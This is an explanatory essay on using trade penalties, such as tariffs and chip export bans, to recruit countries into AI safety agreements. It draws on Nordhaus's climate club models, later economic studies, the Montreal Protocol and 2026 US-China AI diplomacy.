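# Trade penalties on non-members as a way to recruit countries to AI agreements

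## How a trade penalty on outsiders is meant to bring them into an agreement

A trade penalty on non-members is a tariff, an import or export ban, or a refusal of licences that a group of states applies to a country for staying outside their agreement. Governments have used such penalties to protect the ozone layer and fish stocks, and the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" that would use them to cut carbon emissions. Several draft treaties on advanced AI use the same idea. Under them, states that accept limits on powerful models would withhold AI chips (the processors that developers use in bulk to train and run large models) from states that refuse. No authority can order a government to sign, so the members try to make staying out worse for a country than joining.

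### Free-riding

Suppose a group of states caps the computing power that any developer may use to train one model, and requires developers to pass safety tests before release. If the rules work, the world becomes safer, including for states that didn't sign. But a non-member's companies can still train whatever they like, win customers from the members' companies and hire their researchers. Economists call this free-riding, because the non-member benefits from others' restraint without sharing the burden.

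An invented example shows why free-riding is hard to stop. Suppose each of six identical states loses 13 a year by holding back, but its restraint makes all six, itself included, safer by an amount worth 3 to each. If all six hold back, each gains 18 and loses 13, for a net gain of 5. If none do, each gets 0, so all six prefer the agreement to having none. But a state that leaves the restraint to the other five gains 15 and loses nothing, which is 10 better than it would do inside the agreement. Every state has the same incentive to leave, so the agreement unravels unless something changes the payoffs.

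Companies face the same competitive pressure as countries. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work. At the end of November, the company cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards across the industry, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

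The comparison with carbon holds only partly. A tonne of carbon dioxide from an outsider adds a little to a large total, whereas one outsider's badly controlled model might cause the accident that the members are holding back to avoid. If so, the outsider's 15 is less secure than it looks, and the members' restraint benefits them less too. A government may also not believe in the danger. It then stays out because joining looks like a bad bargain, not because it wants a free ride. It puts no value on the 3 that its own restraint would bring it, so it sees joining as a loss of the full 13.

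### Recruiting, keeping production at home, and slowing a rival

Governments that penalise outsiders can have three different aims, which officials' speeches tend not to distinguish. The first is to recruit the outsider, by getting it to join the agreement or adopt its rules. The second is to stop production from moving. If members' rules make training expensive at home, their companies may shift it to data centres in a non-member, and a charge or ban can prevent that even if the non-member never joins. The third is to slow a particular rival state, regardless of the rules it adopts.

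One can distinguish the motives for a trade penalty by asking whether the state would lift it if the target accepted the rules. A state that wanted to recruit the target would lift it at once. A state that wanted to keep its factories or data centres at home could also lift it, because the target's producers would now bear the same costs. A state that wanted to stay ahead would have no reason to lift it, because its rival would then catch up.

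Recent American statements about China mostly describe the aim of staying ahead. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that "we're leading China by a lot and we're going to keep it that way" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither man named a rule that China could adopt in return for unrestricted chips. Elbridge Colby, the top policy official at the Pentagon, denies that Washington is "pursuing the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). But he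 was talking about strategy in general, and a government can slow a rival in one technology without trying to strangle it.

Trump has also said he wants to keep production at home, with no safety agreement attached. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he said in a November briefing that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

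### Four kinds of penalty

A uniform tariff charges the same percentage duty on all imports from non-members. It is easy to administer because customs officers need to know only where a shipment comes from. The burden on a non-member depends on how much it sells to members, not on what it does with AI. A 5 percent duty comes to $10 billion on exports of $200 billion but only $1 billion on exports of $20 billion, even if the smaller exporter trains the more dangerous models. Consumers in member countries also pay part of the duty through higher prices.

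A ban on trade in the regulated good stops members from buying it from outsiders or selling it to them. For AI, that would mean models and the services that run on them. The ban directly affects the regulated industry, but it does little to a country whose AI companies rely on a large home market. It is also hard to enforce because software crosses borders without passing through customs.

A charge on embodied content varies with what went into making a product, such as the emissions from a steel mill or the use of an unsupervised AI model to design a car. It suits the aim of keeping production at home because it puts the outsider's exporters and the members' producers on the same footing. But embodied content is hard to measure. Two identical cars can be made in very different ways, and inspecting the cars won't show how, so members must audit factories abroad or trust the exporter's paperwork.

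Finally, members can refuse to supply something the outsider needs and cannot easily make, such as AI chips, the machines that make them, or access to the members' best models. Governments usually do this through export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods abroad. Where a handful of firms supply the world, a refusal can hurt the outsider far more than a tariff. But it also gives the outsider a strong reason to build its own supply, which can make the penalty ineffective.

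### When joining pays

If five of the six invented states announce a penalty that costs the sixth 14 a year, the sixth joins. It gets 5 inside the agreement and only 1 outside, because the penalty takes away 14 of the 15 it gains from free riding.

The figure of 14 assumes that the state can replace nothing of what the members withhold. In practice it can make some of it at home or buy it from other non-members. Write J for the net cost of joining (here 10), P for the full penalty and s for the share that alternative supply replaces. The state joins if

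P × (1 − s) > J

| Share replaced (s) | Effective penalty | Result outside | Result inside | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14 | 1 | 5 | joins |
| one fifth | 11.2 | 3.8 | 5 | joins |
| two sevenths | 10 | 5 | 5 | indifferent |
| two fifths | 8.4 | 6.6 | 5 | stays out |

A modest rise in replacement supply, from one fifth to two fifths of what the members withhold, reverses the decision. To recruit a state that can replace two fifths, the members would have to raise the full penalty above 16.7. The formula is crude in that it counts replacements by worth rather than number, so home-made chips that do half the work of the withheld ones replace half as much as a shipping count suggests. Other buyers weaken a tariff in the same way that other suppliers weaken the penalty here.

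The members' position gets harder over time if the outsider can replace more of the lost trade. Suppose it can replace one fifth for the first two years and two fifths from the third year on. Over five years, joining costs it 50, while staying out costs 2 × 11.2 plus 3 × 8.4, or 47.6. A government that looks five years ahead would therefore stay out from the start, even though the penalty exceeds the cost of joining in each of the first two years. Both Trump and Bessent have described something like this in China. AsiaOne reports that Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence, as the Chinese "try to build out their own chip stack", though he thought they were probably many years behind. Trump said, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves."

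The outsider must also believe that the penalty will end once it meets the release condition, the stated action required of it. If it thinks there is a chance k that members will go on withholding chips after it joins, joining saves it only part of the expected penalty, and it will join only if (1 − k) × P × (1 − s) > J. With one fifth of the chips replaced, the outsider stays out if k exceeds about 11 percent. A Chinese official who has heard an American president promise to preserve America's lead might reasonably have more doubt than that.

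J is larger for a state that thinks it leads, because accepting a common cap means giving up that lead, whereas a state that trails gives up little and might even welcome a cap. Trump made this point in September, when he said that other countries wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". On that view J is very large for the United States, which matters because most schemes for penalising outsiders assume that the United States will be a member.

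### What the penalty costs the members

The outsider will ask whether the members would really impose the penalty. In the invented example, each of the five members gets 2 without the sixth state and 5 with it, so its joining is worth 3 to each member and 15 to all of them together. Imposing the penalty would bring the members costs of their own, such as lost sales and more expensive imports, plus any harm from the outsider's retaliation. The threat is credible only if these costs total less than 15. If the penalty costs the members 6 and retaliation costs them another 5, the total is 11 and they would carry out the threat. If retaliation costs them 10 instead, the total is 16, and the outsider can ignore the threat even though the penalty would hurt it badly.

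A threat that works costs the members almost nothing, since they never have to carry it out. If the target refuses, they bear the cost of the penalty, and the target may still not join. If they give the penalty an even chance of success, its expected benefit to them is only 7.5, which doesn't justify a cost of 11. They might impose it anyway to keep others from leaving, because if a second state drops out, each of the remaining four gains 12 at a cost of 13, which is worse than having no agreement.

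Members rarely share the cost of the penalty evenly, either. If one member makes all the chips, it may bear the whole 6 in lost sales for a gain of 3, and it will refuse unless the others compensate it. Free-riding then reappears inside the agreement, as each member hopes another will impose the penalty. Similar disputes arise within a single government. KJZZ reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has taken the harder line.

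Six questions about any actual penalty follow from this arithmetic:

- What does it cost the target?
- What does it cost the members, and which of them pays?
- How much alternative supply does the target have, and how fast can that supply grow?
- What is the release condition, and does the target believe it?
- How can the target retaliate?
- Is the penalty lawful? An unlawful one hands the target a legal claim and makes it harder for hesitant members to take part.

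### AI agreements in December 2026

The United States and China, the two countries whose restraint would matter most, have so far agreed to talk. In September 2026, during Xi's visit, they held what *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes as their first AI dialogue. The official announcements followed within days. The White House text uses the term "Super Intelligence Dialogue", because Trump prefers "super intelligence", and the Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue", but the quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the two match closely in substance. Both provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another exchange by or in November, and a channel for incidents.

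On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

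Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump told NBC television they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "we didn't get into the definition" of the minimum. It also reports that he said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Back in Washington he spoke of "joint guardrails", again without giving any content, date or method. Bessent added that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. Neither government had explained how that would work by 28 November, when *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported the agreement.

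None of these statements includes a cap, inspections or a procedure for third countries to join, so there is not yet an agreement that a trade penalty could recruit countries to. The chip restrictions are separate. The Commerce Department tightened them again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, extending them to data centres in other countries where Chinese entities rent compute.

The next occasion is the summit of the G20, the group of the largest economies, in Miami on 14–15 December (UA.News, *Trump says he expects all G20 leaders at Florida summit*). Trump and Xi expect to meet there for the fourth time this year, with issues still unresolved that include their tariff truce, which expires in January 2027. The G20 as a whole looks unlikely to agree on AI rules. Washington, as host, planned to press the other members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *US will ask the G20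 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026). Two days after that report, the group endorsed principles for emerging technologies that aim to speed up innovation, investment and growth, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Any definition of "minimum guardrails" from Miami is more likely to come from the two presidents' own meeting.

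## Nordhaus's climate club and its simulated tariffs

In January 2015 the Yale economist William Nordhaus used his presidential address to the American Economic Association to discuss free-riding in climate treaties. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide, such as $25 a ton, which each could reach through a tax, a market in emission permits or both. Members would charge non-members a uniform tariff. In his simulations, a tariff of a few percent brought in almost every region of the world, provided the carbon price was no higher than about $50 a ton. He offered the club as an extended example rather than a draft treaty, and warned that it could endanger the world trading system. Later economists have kept the basic design but changed the assumptions, especially that non-members would not retaliate.

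### What a country does on its own

Nordhaus starts from a country's welfare, W, which equals its output, Q, minus what it spends on cutting emissions, A, minus the damage it suffers from climate change, D:

W = Q − A − D

In the simplest version of the model, countries differ only in size. A country's spending is A = αμ²Q, where α is a constant and μ is the share of its emissions that it cuts, so spending rises with the square of that share. Its damage is D = θγE, where E is world emissions, γ is the harm one more ton does to the world, and θ is the country's share of world output, which is also its share of the harm.

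A country that looks only after itself cuts emissions until avoiding the last ton costs as much as the damage that ton would do to the country. If σ is emissions per dollar of output, avoiding the last ton costs 2αμ/σ, and the damage to the country is θγ. The carbon price that it chooses on its own, τ, is therefore

τ = θγ

If γ, the worldwide harm from a ton of emissions, is $25, a country that produces a fifth of the world's output would set a price of $5 a ton, and one that produces a hundredth would set 25 cents. The efficient price for both is $25, because it counts the harm to everyone. The world average price is the efficient price multiplied by the sum of the squared output shares. That would be a tenth of the efficient price if there were ten countries of equal size, and it is about 12 percent given the actual sizes of national economies.

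### Why coalitions without penalties stop at two or three members

Two countries that take into account the climate damage their emissions do to each other will both raise their carbon price, and both will gain. Nordhaus found that such a pair does not grow to include every country, and his cost and damage functions are simple enough that this can be checked by hand.

In a model with identical countries, each country acting alone spends 1 unit on cutting emissions, and its cuts are worth 2 units to every country, itself included. Cutting m times as much costs m² and gives every country 2m. In a coalition of m members, each member takes account of the damage to all m and so cuts m times as much as it would alone. It pays m² and receives 2m from each of the m members, for a net gain of m². If it leaves, it returns to its solo cuts, which are worth 1 to it after costs. The other m − 1 members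 each scale back to m − 1 times their solo cuts, so the country still receives 2(m − 1)² from them.

| Members | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | stays |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | indifferent |
| 4 | 16 | 19 | leaves |
| 5 | 25 | 33 | leaves |

The limit doesn't depend on the number of countries. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, with an average carbon price a fifth of the efficient one. The limit also doesn't depend on γ, the harm per ton, so a more dangerous pollutant doesn't produce a larger coalition. If AI risk worked the same way, stronger evidence of danger would make each government more careful in its own interest but wouldn't enlarge the group willing to bind itself.

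The result may not apply to AI risk, because it depends on each ton of carbon dioxide doing the same harm as the last. Nordhaus points out that a catastrophic threshold would raise different problems. Several combinations of effort could keep the world below the threshold, and an agreement might survive if one country left but not if several did.

Nordhaus also checked his model against the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which gave binding emission targets to a group of mostly rich countries and had no trade penalties. He started his full simulation with those countries as members and no tariff. In every run the coalition fell apart, and each country ended up setting its own low carbon price.

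### Fifteen regions and forty-four versions of the club

The full simulation covers a single period and divides the world into 15 regions, including the United States, the European Union, China and India. It uses output, emissions and trade figures for 2011. Each region weighs its spending on emission cuts, the climate damage it avoids and its gains or losses from tariffs, and joins the club if that leaves it better off.

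Nordhaus used a program to find which clubs would last. It starts with a set of members and picks a random group of regions to join or leave. If every region in the group gains from switching, the program adopts the new membership. It repeats this for up to 50,000 rounds, stopping earlier if no group can gain or the memberships begin to recur. This test is stricter than checking whether any single country would leave, because a club must also withstand several countries leaving or joining together.

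Nordhaus tried four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from 0 to 10 percent, and in each case set the carbon price equal to the global harm per ton of emissions. Of the 44 combinations, 38 produced a stable club.

| Carbon price per ton | Emission cut if all join | Regions that join |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | all or most, even at very low tariffs |
| $25 | 18% | 9 of 15 at a 1% tariff; all from about 2% |
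| $50 | 36% | about 3, in shifting line-ups, at 2%; 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | about 4, in shifting line-ups, at 9%; still not all at 10% |

With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. The Climate Club that the G7 countries launched in 2023 also has no penalties for staying out, so by Nordhaus's reasoning, membership shouldn't lead a government to cut emissions more than it would have anyway.

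The $100 club fails because the cost of joining rises much faster than the carbon price. If abatement costs are quadratic, raising both the harm per ton and the carbon price from $25 to $100 makes the net cost of joining sixteen times as large, while a given tariff hurts no more than before. At mid-range tariffs, the $100 target even produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff. The few members bought too little from them for it to hurt much. A tariff of a few percent can therefore support a modest obligation but not a severe one. If a cap on AI training would cost a leading country far more than a $25 carbon price, a tariff that small won't persuade it to join.

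Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88 percent of cases, the EU in 83 percent, the United States in 70 percent, China in 63 percent and South Africa in 45 percent. The regions most likely to join were those that trade a lot, expect high climate damage and emit little per dollar of output. South Africa depends heavily on carbon, so it had to choose between expensive emissions cuts and expensive tariffs.

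### What a 2 percent tariff costs the United States

Nordhaus's figures for the United States, in 2011 dollars per year, show how close the decision can be. At a carbon price of $25, joining would raise American spending on emission cuts from $0.3 billion to $11.9 billion and spare the country $3.4 billion of climate damage, for a net cost of $8.2 billion. If the other 14 regions are members and charge a 2 percent tariff, staying out would cost $10 billion, so the United States joins and is better off by less than $2 billion.

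If the United States stayed out, it would emit about 800 million more tons a year and do $16 billion of damage to other countries. The $10 billion penalty equals well over half of that damage. For all 15 regions together, the damage to others is $124 billion and the regions' own losses from staying out are $102 billion. Nordhaus called this match surprising. It depends on the particular numbers, because a country's exports happen to be roughly proportional to the damage its emissions do abroad, and a similar relationship need not hold for AI.

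Most earlier proposals penalized non-members with a charge on the carbon embodied in each import. Nordhaus rejected this as a way to recruit members because it covers only the emissions from producing traded goods. American coal-fired power stations are a major source of carbon dioxide, but the country exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a carbon charge would hardly affect them. Such charges are also complicated to design. He argued that the penalty should fall on all of an outsider's exports, because all of its emissions harm others. The uniform tariff is also deliberately all-or-nothing. An outsider that makes half the required effort pays the same as one that makes none, so it has only two options to compare.

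Two later models support Nordhaus on the weakness of carbon charges. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, find that the most effective carbon border taxes self-interested governments could levy would achieve only 3.4 percent of the extra emission cuts that full cooperation would bring. This is because industries that export little account for most emissions, and a tax based on an industry's average emissions gives no single firm a reason to reduce its own. Bourany (2025), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, estimates that a carbon charge would have to reach $1,250 a ton to be as strong a deterrent as a 50 percent uniform tariff. Producing a dollar of output typically emits only about 0.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a charge of $100 a ton adds about 3 percent to its price.

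### Why members would carry out the threat

Most sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, but Nordhaus's argument rests on an exception that economists call the optimal tariff. When a large importer taxes its purchases, it buys less, and foreign sellers lower their prices to keep some of the trade, so they pay part of the tariff.

Suppose a large country imports 100 million units of a good at $10 each and imposes a 5 percent tariff. Sellers cut their price to $9.80, buyers pay $10.29 with the duty, and imports fall to 97 million units. The government collects about $47.5 million and buyers lose about $28.6 million from the higher price, so the country gains about $19 million. Foreign sellers lose slightly more than that. A small country can't move the world price, so its buyers would pay the full $10.50 and lose more than the government collected.

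A country gains from raising its tariff only up to an optimal rate. With further increases, it loses more from reduced trade than it gains from cheaper imports. Nordhaus took his estimates of these effects from an existing trade model and kept his tariffs low. At those rates, members would want to impose the penalty even if they cared nothing about the climate.

This income makes up a large part of the reward for joining. In another of Nordhaus's examples, the carbon price is $25, the tariff is 4 percent and all the other high-income countries are members. Staying out costs the United States $15.6 billion in trade losses, while joining brings it $36.7 billion from its own tariff on the remaining outsiders. Including the costs and benefits of climate policy, the United States is $44.1 billion better off as a member. Without the tariff income, it would be only $7.4 billion better off.

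Members lose their tariff income once the last outsiders join, which gives outsiders one more reason to doubt that joining would end the penalty.

Unlike a country that imposes a tariff, a country that stops selling to an outsider collects no duty, and it loses its whole profit on those sales. If a product costs $6 to make and sells for $10, refusing to sell 100 million units costs the seller's economy $400 million. A modest export tax can benefit the country that imposes it, as Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's formulas show, because a country with few competitors can push up the price that foreigners pay. But the tax raises money only while the sales continue. Nordhaus's argument that the threat of tariffs is credible therefore doesn't apply to AI treaties that would withhold chips.

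### What happens when outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate against the tariff, because his scheme changes trade law to forbid it. Without that rule, an outsider that is a large importer can use the optimal tariff too.

Among later models, *Trade sanctions and the stability of climate coalitions* (Hagen and Schneider, 2021) compares coalitions with no tariffs, with tariffs on outsiders, and with tariffs in both directions. Bourany looked for the mix of members, carbon price and tariff that would be best for the world as a whole, first assuming that outsiders don't retaliate and then that they do. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) models a club in which a small group of leading countries demands less of other countries than of itself.

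| Model | Penalty | Who takes part | Under retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | uniform tariff, up to 10% | all 15 regions at $25 and about 2% | assumed not to happen |
| Hagen and Schneider | uniform tariff, 1% to 10% | larger coalitions than without tariffs | only coalitions with over half of world GDP last |
| Farrokhi and Lashkaripour | the import and export taxes that benefit members most | all 19 regions, at $36 to $89 | already included |
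| Bourany | uniform tariff of 50% | all but several fossil-fuel producers, at $110 | high carbon taxes become harder to sustain, but a large enough club can force everyone in |
| Iverson | uniform tariff | US and EU lead; the rest set 43% of their carbon price | demands kept low enough to avoid it |

Hagen and Schneider's threshold is a warning against starting with a small club. Its members pay for their emission cuts and lose export markets to retaliation, while their own tariffs do little harm to outsiders that can sell elsewhere. A club with more than half of the world economy can do more damage than it suffers. The United States and Europe matter most because they import so much, and coalitions without them were unlikely to last in the simulations. Even when a club survives retaliation, the extra tariffs can cancel out the benefit of lower emissions.

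Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's result looks much more hopeful, because every country joins even though outsiders retaliate. This is partly by construction, since they report the highest carbon price that every country accepts. That price is $36 a ton with the EU as the only founder, $53 with the EU and the United States, and $89 with China as a third founder. The $89 price would cut global emissions by 28 percent. The penalties are also much heavier than Nordhaus's. The import and export taxes typically have a combined effect of about 17 percent, and members also trade freely with one another.

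In the simulation, when the EU and the United States start the club at $53, Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join because they trade heavily with the founders. Each new member adds to the penalty on countries still outside. China joins later, and India and Australia join last. But the model treats the founders as committed from the start. It requires the club to leave them better off than they would be without it, but it doesn't let the United States leave and free-ride on Europe. The simulation therefore leaves out the hardest step for an AI agreement, which is getting the two countries that would have to lead it to commit when they are also the main rivals.

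Bourany found that general tariffs cannot bring every country into a climate club. A country cut off from trade loses only what it gained from trading, and for Russia or Iran that loss is smaller than the loss from giving up oil and gas. His best club therefore leaves them out, along with other former Soviet countries, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria. It also sets a carbon tax of $110 instead of the $130 that would be best if no country could free-ride, because some poorer countries in South Asia, Africa and the Middle East would refuse the higher rate whatever the tariff. Tariffs aimed directly at oil and gas exports, which the holdouts most needed to sell, brought in every country.

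In Iverson's tiered club, the United States and the EU set a carbon price at 60 percent of the global harm per ton, and other countries must set at least 43 percent of that price or face tariffs. The world then achieves 32 percent of the efficient emission cuts, compared with 7 percent if every country acts alone and 9 percent if the United States and the EU form an ordinary club that nobody else joins. These figures correct a calibration error in earlier versions of the paper. The scheme works because the leaders do more when they know others will match part of whatever they do, and because the demand on the others is small enough that complying costs them less than a trade war. Iverson had to assume how much the leaders could demand before other countries would prefer a trade war, and the percentages depend on that assumption. If the United States and the EU don't cooperate with each other,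 the share of efficient cuts achieved falls to 16 percent.

Tariffs also cost some members more than others. In *Trade Policy as Climate Policy*, Devarajan, Go and colleagues replaced Nordhaus's single product with many industries and cross-border supply chains, and found that a stable club needed higher tariffs than his. If the United States stayed out, for example, Mexico and Canada would damage their own economies by taxing American goods that their factories depend on. Penalties worked best against a single holdout with nowhere else to sell, as in Nordhaus's $10 billion example.

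All these models compare a world with the club to one without it, and they reveal little about how a club would cope with obligations that tighten over the years. In 2015 Nordhaus left that question to future research and said that very deep emissions cuts would need cheaper technology as well as a club. His 2021 paper, *Dynamic climate clubs*, aimed to move beyond the single-period analysis of the early models.

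The most recent proposal, Mavroidis and Tarr's *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026), would have members commit to net-zero emissions by 2050 and charge outsiders a uniform surcharge of at most 10 percent, with steeper import tariffs and export taxes on carbon-intensive goods. Members that missed their interim targets would pay a rising tariff, and poorer members could draw on a fund. Mavroidis and Tarr hope that a few willing countries could start the club and that staying out would become more costly as others joined. They concede that it may be crucial for the United States to join, or at least not to take countermeasures.

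## The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with countries outside the treaty

The Montreal Protocol is the treaty that phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which filters ultraviolet radiation in the upper atmosphere. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, insulating foam and electronics factories. Governments agreed on the Protocol in September 1987, it took effect in January 1989, and every country has since joined. It bans trade with non-members in the harmful chemicals and in some goods that contain them, whereas Nordhaus's club would tax everything a non-member sells to members. People who favour trade penalties often cite the Protocol as the case where they worked. But members also offered outsiders money, extra time and new technology, so the ban doesn't fully explain why countries joined.

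### What Article 4 bans

The 1987 version of *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), required members to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. The export rule was weaker because it applied only to developing-country members, which had to stop selling the chemicals to non-members from 1993.

Rich members could still sell to non-members. The treaty calculates a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a member could no longer subtract its exports to non-members. If a country made 100 tonnes and sold 20 of them to non-members, its official consumption would rise from 80 tonnes to 100, and it would have to make cuts at home to stay within its limit. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review of the treaty's first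 decade, explains that this gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers' governments to join.

Amendments in the 1990s extended the export ban to all members and added more chemicals. The dates below are based on the amended text that UNEP publishes, the OECD review and when the amendments took effect.

| Ban on trade with non-members | Took effect |
|---|---|
| Imports of the main CFCs and halons (used in fire extinguishers) | 1 January 1990 |
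| Exports of the same chemicals | 1 January 1993 |
| Imports of listed products containing them | by May 1993 |
| Trade in other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform | August 1993 |
| Trade in HBFCs, a minor group | June 1995 |
| Trade in methyl bromide, a pesticide | by November 2000 |
| Trade in HCFCs, an early substitute for CFCs | 1 January 2004 |
| Imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them | never |

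An amendment of 2016 will extend the bans to HFCs, a later group of substitutes that are strong greenhouse gases, from 2033.

The list of products containing the chemicals had six categories: vehicle air conditioners, refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and partly processed ingredients for plastic foam. Members never drew up similar lists for the chemicals they added later. The phase-out deadlines for those chemicals would have come before the product bans, and by then the main producers had joined.

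Article 4 also raised the possibility of a much wider ban, on goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing any. Factories used CFCs to clean electronic parts and flash-freeze food, so the ban could have covered a huge range of goods. Members had to decide by January 1994 whether it was feasible, and in 1992, in UNEP's *Decision IV/27*, they asked the treaty's expert panel to study it. The panel reported that customs laboratories could find traces of the chemicals in some goods at great expense, but could find nothing in others, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. It judged that detection would cost far more than the benefit to the ozone layer was worth. The members accepted this in UNEP's *Decision V/17* in 1993, ruling the ban "not feasible" at that stage and asking the panel to look again at regular intervals. Anyone who wanted to penalise goods made with the help of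 AI would have the same difficulty detecting them.

Members also promised to discourage exports to non-members of the technology for making the chemicals, and to give no new subsidies, credits or guarantees for exports of factories that would make them. These rules don't cover equipment for recycling the chemicals or developing alternatives.

Under Paragraph 8 of the article, a non-member can escape the bans without joining if a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the treaty's controls and it has submitted data to prove this. The 1987 version exempted only the country's exports to members, while the amended version also exempts its imports from them. A notice from the British government's Global Atmosphere Division gave non-members until 31 March 1993 to notify the secretariat and send their data. The titles of UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol*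 name Colombia in 1992 and Belgium, Poland and Portugal in 2005. The treaty treated the last three as non-members for one group of chemicals because they had not yet accepted the relevant amendment.

### Who joined, and what brought them in

By early 1990, developing countries outside the treaty faced an import ban already in force and heavier bans scheduled to follow. Joining would require little of them at first, because the treaty gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person ten extra years to meet their obligations. Even so, most of the large ones stayed out. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) cites the American negotiator Richard Benedick, who counted only Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela as members among the major CFC-using developing countries. His list seems slightly incomplete, because Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand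 also joined in 1989. All three depended on exporting manufactured goods to rich countries, so the ban should have persuaded countries like them first.

India and China said they would join only if they received adequate financial help. In June 1990 the members agreed in London to create a fund that would pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. It started with $160 million for 1991–93, plus $80 million to cover India and China. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

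DeSombre argues that the ban could do little to a country able to make its own CFCs, which were cheap and easy to produce. India and China could replace nearly all of what the members withheld, so even a severe penalty would have had much less effect on them. Several such producers outside the treaty might also have supplied other non-members and formed a rival trading bloc. Once the fund had brought the big producers into the treaty, countries that only used the chemicals had nowhere else to buy them. The OECD review largely agrees, but considers it impossible to measure how much each inducement contributed.

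South Korea is the best evidence that the ban brought countries into the treaty. Its output of the chemicals rose from 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates put its cost of adapting well above what the fund was likely to pay. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty's trade rules threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined in 1992. Korea counted as a developing country at the time, so it could still hope for some money from the fund and extra years to comply. Changes in its consumption later moved it out of that category and back, and it then agreed to a request not to draw on the fund.

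Most electronic goods contain no CFCs, so the threat to Korea's largest exports came mainly from the clause on goods made with CFCs but not containing them. The members decided that clause was unworkable the year after Korea joined. If fear for its electronics exports is what made Korea join, then the Protocol's most impressive recruit responded to a penalty that nobody could have enforced. But in 1992 Korean officials couldn't have counted on the clause being unenforceable, and some of the country's other exports would have been on the product list.

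Consumers also pushed exporters to stop using CFCs. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58 percent between 1988 and 1991, before any product ban took effect, while Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free designs increased their exports. This helped persuade China to move its deadline for phasing out CFCs and halons five years earlier.

Cheap substitutes for CFCs explain less of the early recruitment than people often assume, because they weren't on sale when most governments were deciding whether to sign. DuPont, the largest American producer, stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s and began again only in 1986, when international controls looked likely. By 1988 competitively priced alternatives were available for some uses, such as electronics and food packaging, but many others sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced. Producers developed them anyway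 because the treaty guaranteed customers. The United States also taxed CFCs, at $1.37 a pound in 1990 and $5.35 by 1995, which roughly tripled the price of many ozone-depleting chemicals there. Some industries ended up saving money by switching. Cheap alternatives later made it easier for members to tighten the treaty and for late joiners to comply.

Developing countries that joined did not have to freeze their use of CFCs until 1999. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of the main CFCs and halons rose by 95 percent in China and 193 percent in India, while it fell by 88 percent in the European Union. The treaty's fund gave some developing countries a reason to build more plants, because it paid more compensation for more capacity. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The fund's committee disallowed this kind of payment and refused to pay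 for plants built after August 1995. An AI agreement that offered states a long grace period to join would run a greater risk, since a country could train its most dangerous models before its obligations began.

### Barrett's model and Wagner's estimate

The economist Scott Barrett gave the best-known theoretical account in 1997, in *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements*. In his model, identical countries each have a polluting firm that sells at home and abroad, and the members of an agreement to cut pollution refuse to trade with non-members. A government that stays out spares its firm the cost of cutting pollution and still benefits from other countries' cuts, but its firm loses the members' markets. Barrett showed that a credible threat to cut off trade can keep every country in the agreement, so the threat is never carried out and trade continues.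 If trade law forbade the threat, countries in the model would cut pollution too little.

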